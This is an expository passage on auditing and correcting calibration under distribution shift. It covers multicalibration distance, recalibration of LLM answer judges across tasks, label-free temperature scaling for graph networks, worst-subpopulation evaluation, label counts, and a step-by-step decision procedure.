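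Even a group on the list may be too rare to check. A group that makes up 0.01% of the source has a 37% chance of not appearing among 10,000 source cases. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues therefore weight each group's error by its size, so that a group too rare to detect cannot dominate the result. This makes the measure practical, but a user whose target is that rare group learns almost nothing from it.

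The choice of measure also matters. Derhake and colleagues prove that in general no finite sample can determine how far a predictor is from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated one. Suppose, for example, that three equally common kinds of patient have risks of 90%, 10% and 90%, one group contains the first two kinds, and another contains the last two. Forecasting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on both groups. If the first risk is 90.001% instead, only the true risks are perfectly calibrated on both, and the forecast of 0.5 is about 0.4 away from them on average. A sample of feasible size cannot distinguish these two situations, so it cannot show whether the distance is zero or about 0.4. The violations summed in the usual audit barely change between the two, so the user can estimate them.

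### A test of transfer between tasks

Afrin and Shihab compared several corrections on language models that grade answers. Each model, called a judge, reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and states the probability that the candidate is correct. The eight tasks had 40 questions each and included maths problems, programming, summaries and yes-or-no questions. For each transfer, they fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another, the target task. They used the target task's other 16 answers as a small labelled sample.

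There were 1,176 transfers in total. Of these, 448 came from eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters, 224 from four judges with 7 to 9 billion, and 56 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. The remaining 448 were repeats of the first eight judges' transfers on answers from a second model.

Afrin and Shihab also tested the methods on artificial shifts of known types, because results on real tasks cannot show why weighting sometimes fails. They measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and label. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

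| Artificial shift | Uncorrected for shift | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift designed to need weighting | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Change in η only | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first row, answers with low scores were right 75% of the time and answers with high scores 25% of the time. High scores were common in the source and low scores in the target. The Platt curve was constrained not to decrease as scores rose, so it could not represent this pattern, and the best fit depended on which scores were common. Weighting improved the fit on the target, but the forecasts were still no better than forecasting 50% every time. This control therefore shows that the weighting works as intended, not that the forecasts are useful. Any user can run such a control,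 because it needs only labelled source data and an artificial shift.

Weighting made no difference on the real tasks, where the average Brier score for the eight small judges was 0.362 with or without it. Afrin and Shihab had limited the largest weights and rescaled them all to average 1. The classifier's median AUROC was 1.0, but the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which is the misleading combination described above. They conclude that the source and target texts do not overlap in the representation they used.

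That is plausible for maths problems and computer code, but the AUROC is weak evidence for it. The classifier used the words and word pairs in about 40 texts and was not tested on held-out texts, so it might have separated two samples from the same task almost as well.

The next table gives the results for the eight small judges. Each method's Brier score is the raw average of 0.414 plus the method's average change. Harm is the share of transfers in which a correction worsened the Brier score.

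| Method | Brier score | Harm | Harm on the second model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source labels | 0.362 | 34% | 24% |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 0.362 | 34% | 23% |
| Label-shift correction | 0.437 | 49% | 59% |
| Temperature scaling, source labels | 0.267 | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature scaling, all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% | 11% |
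| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% | 5% |

In their summary, Afrin and Shihab compare 34% harm for Platt scaling on source labels with 9% for temperature scaling on target labels, so both the method and the labels differ. Using target labels reduced harm from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. The 95% intervals for the 13% and 9% figures are 2% to 26% and 0% to 24%, so the benefit of target labels for temperature scaling is uncertain.

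Even the best score, 0.243, is barely below the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%, and much of the improvement probably came from moving overconfident scores towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, had a raw score of 0.232. Platt scaling on source labels worsened this to 0.284, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels improved it to 0.180, without harm in any of the 56 transfers. This is only one judge, but the result suggests that a correction fitted on another task becomes riskier as the original forecasts improve.

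The label-shift correction was the only method that made the average score worse. Afrin and Shihab infer that the difference between tasks is not a label shift. Another possible reason is that the correction requires accurate source forecasts but had only 24 source labels to fit them. It helped in the artificial label shift, where each source sample had 200 items.

They also tested a popular warning sign, the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers. The raw scores' error on the 16 labelled target answers predicted the error after recalibration more reliably. A judge that still ranks answers well on the new task can also be miscalibrated by any amount, because temperature scaling changes the probabilities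 without changing the ranking.

This is a preprint with small samples and mostly small models. The transfers reuse the same 40 questions per task, so they provide much less independent evidence than the number 1,176 suggests. For two tasks, the labels came from overlap with a reference text and, in doubtful cases, from a small language model. Ten splits of the questions gave similar results, and temperature scaling on target labels was always best or tied for best.

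### A certificate of failure

Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify that a correction has failed. Write r_P and r_Q for the shares of correct answers in the source and target, and m_P and m_Q for the average forecasts. The calibration error on the target is at least |r_Q − m_Q|, so by the triangle inequality

CE_Q(f) ≥ |r_Q − r_P| − |m_Q − m_P| − |r_P − m_P|.

With estimates from n labelled cases in each task, the certificate subtracts a margin of 6e, where

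e = √( ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n )

for K candidate corrections and a confidence of 1 − δ. With six candidates, 95% confidence and 16 labels, e is 0.44 and the margin is about 2.7. The certificate can then never reject anything, because differences between shares cannot exceed 1. Even with 1,024 labels, the margin is 0.33.

In synthetic populations, nearly all the corrections had a calibration error above 0.10. The certificate detected none of these with 256 labels, 2.3% with 512 and 12.8% with 1,024. The error it certified never exceeded the true error, but a correction it does not reject may still be badly calibrated.

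A user with labelled target cases can avoid part of this weakness by comparing r_Q with m_Q directly, which removes the source estimates and reduces the margin from 6e to 2e. With 1,024 labels, the user could reject a correction at the 0.10 tolerance when the observed difference exceeds 0.21, instead of 0.43. This test is never weaker than the certificate, because the triangle inequality can only lower the bound.

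### Replacing labels with an estimate of accuracy

A second test comes from graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using the features of each item and its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, proves that in an idealised model a single temperature restores calibration after a shift. The user can find this temperature from the target accuracy alone, by choosing the value at which average confidence equals that accuracy.

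Bahi estimates accuracy without labels using Garg and colleagues' threshold method and, separately, by checking how often the predictions agree after small changes to the features or links. He then uses the lower estimate. In a simulation, this reduced the calibration error from 0.203 to 0.100. He then added noise to the features in five real networks.

| Network | No correction | Source temperature | Label-free temperature | Temperature from target labels |
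|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

The label-free method was worse than no correction on all five networks, a failure that did not appear in the simulation. On amazon-ratings, the method estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the actual accuracy was 0.38. It therefore raised the average confidence to 0.81, so the calibration error was at least 0.43.

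A single temperature was enough for every network when Bahi fitted it with target labels. The last column is best read as an upper bound, since it does not show how many labels the user would need. The source temperature, which Bahi's theory predicts will fail under shift, improved calibration on four of the five networks. The results show that label-free correction can be much worse than no correction, and the user cannot detect this without labels. They come from three random splits and one artificial kind of shift, so they do not show that label-free correction always fails.

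### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A user without target data can still test the predictor on subpopulations of the source. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a finished model's average loss on the worst subpopulation of mass γ. The user chooses which attributes may define that subpopulation, such as age, region and medical history, but doesn't have to list any groups.

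As in Duchi and colleagues' training method, this is the share γ of cases with the highest expected loss. Nobody observes expected losses, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Divide labelled source cases that played no part in training the predictor into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, and on the others train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes.
3. In the part set aside, average the predicted losses of the share γ of cases for which they are highest.
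4. Correct this average by the difference between actual and predicted losses among those cases.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The correction makes the estimate roughly equal to the actual average loss among the cases the second model picks out. If the second model predicts an average loss of 0.50 for the fifth of cases it ranks worst, and their actual loss averages 0.56, the corrected estimate is about 0.56. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even if the second model's own error shrinks more slowly. But if the second model completely misses a subpopulation with high loss, the predictor looks safer than it is.

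The same calculation gives the smallest size at which performance is still acceptable. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 1 for 10% of cases and 0.2 for the rest. For any γ of at least 0.1, the worst-case loss is then

(0.1 × 1 + (γ − 0.1) × 0.2) / γ = 0.2 + 0.08/γ.

If the user can accept a loss of 0.4, the smallest acceptable γ is 0.4. The model's loss stays within the limit on every larger subpopulation defined by the chosen attributes but exceeds it on some smaller ones.

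Li and colleagues applied the method to predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. They suggest setting γ, the subpopulation's share of the data, to match a group that matters. Here, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data. Even at that size, a simple linear model did about as well as more complicated ones, but for all the models the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average.

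They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2013, the lowest average loss was 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a model based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. But the CLIP model did better in the worst-case evaluation. On images from 2016 to 2018, it also had the lower average loss, at 2.84 compared with 2.94 overall and 3.08 compared with 4.46 for Africa. This is one successful prediction with only four models, so it doesn't prove that the method usually finds the best model.

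The method measures loss, which can be high because the labels are unpredictable, even when the model is well calibrated. To look for miscalibration, the user can replace the loss with Y − f(X). The method then estimates the largest amount by which the share of positives can exceed the average forecast in any subpopulation of mass γ. Repeating it with f(X) − Y estimates the largest shortfall. The larger of the two results is a lower bound on the worst calibration error. For the two kinds of case and a constant forecast of 0.5, this bound equals the correct error of 0.4 at γ = 0.5.

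### How many labels a test needs

For n random target cases, Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed share of positives differs from the true share by more than t with probability at most

2 exp(−2nt²).

About 740 labels, from n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), are enough to estimate the target's base rate to within t = 0.05 at 95% confidence and compare it with the average forecast. But a miscalibrated predictor can pass this test if its overestimates at some forecast levels cancel its underestimates at others, so checking calibration requires labels at each level.

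| What the user tests | Labels for a margin of 0.05 | Labels for a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate, or one forecast level | 738 | 185 |
| Ten forecast levels, with 95% confidence in all of them together | 11,990 | 3,000 |

These numbers hold whatever the true shares are. The usual normal approximation gives about 385 instead of 738 when the share is near 50%, and about 140 when it is near 10%.

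The user can test a forecast with fewer labels by choosing which cases to label. If only 2% of target cases receive a forecast, testing it at the 0.05 margin would require labelling 36,900 random cases, but the forecasts are known in advance, so the user can label just 738 cases with that forecast. This doesn't work when the groups depend on the label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* gives an example with 345 categories that need 91 labels each. If the most common category is ten times as common as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random cases still leaves 59% of the categories with fewer than 91 labels.

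Small samples also make a calibrated predictor look miscalibrated. With ten labels at a forecast of 0.5, the observed share of positives differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Adding up such gaps over many forecast levels gives a large apparent calibration error that is due only to noise.

Proving that forecasts are badly wrong takes far fewer labels. Suppose a judge gives each of 16 answers a 99% chance of being correct, but only 9 are. If the forecasts were calibrated, the chance of seven or more mistakes would be about one in ten billion. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share of correct answers between 22% and 90%, which is a wide range but entirely below 99%.

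Sixteen labels can be enough to fit a useful correction with one parameter, such as temperature scaling, because all the labels are used to estimate a single number and the result only has to be better than the original forecasts, not within 0.05 of the truth. A share estimated from n labels has a typical error of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.125 for 16 labels. As a rough guide, a correction from so few labels helps when the original error is clearly larger than this bound. The small judges' raw scores had a measured calibration error of 0.393, well above it. In the earlier experiments with 20 labelled questions, for which the bound is 0.11, the language models' errors were between 0.059 and 0.109, and fitting a temperature made all of them worse.

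### A decision procedure

The user should always start by setting the largest calibration error they can accept and writing down the assumption that links source and target. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* recommends then checking whether the available data determine the required quantities under that assumption, and collecting target labels if they do not.

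With no target data:

1. List the feature-defined groups that the target might consist of, or choose the smallest plausible mass γ.
2. If there is a list, measure calibration in each group on source labels kept out of training, and correct the groups that fail.
3. If there is no credible list, estimate the worst gap between outcomes and forecasts at mass γ. If it is too large, do not use the predictor on populations that small.
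4. If membership might depend on the label or on something unrecorded, calculate the range of possible base rates. If half its width exceeds the acceptable error, do not promise calibration without target data.

With unlabelled target cases:

1. Check the AUROC on new cases, the average weight before rescaling and the effective sample size. Where there is no overlap, withhold the forecasts or collect labels for the missing kinds of case.
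2. Check whether the features rule out label shift or the assumed mass.
3. Correct the forecasts under every assumption that remains plausible, and compare the average forecasts. If two of them differ by more than twice the acceptable error, no method can guarantee that error, and the user needs labels.
4. If one assumption remains, test its correction on an artificial shift of the same type before applying it. Do not adjust the temperature to an estimated accuracy unless labels confirm the estimate.

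With labelled target cases:

1. Draw the cases at random, or at random within each forecast level, and divide them into one set for fitting and one for testing.
2. With a few dozen labels, compare the average forecast with the share of positives and look for confident mistakes. Fit one parameter if the error is clearly larger than 1/(2√n), and otherwise leave the forecasts alone.
3. With several hundred, test the base rate to within about 0.05. With several thousand, test each forecast level and refit the levels that fail.
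4. Test the final forecasts on the labels set aside, and repeat the test with new labels whenever the population may have changed.
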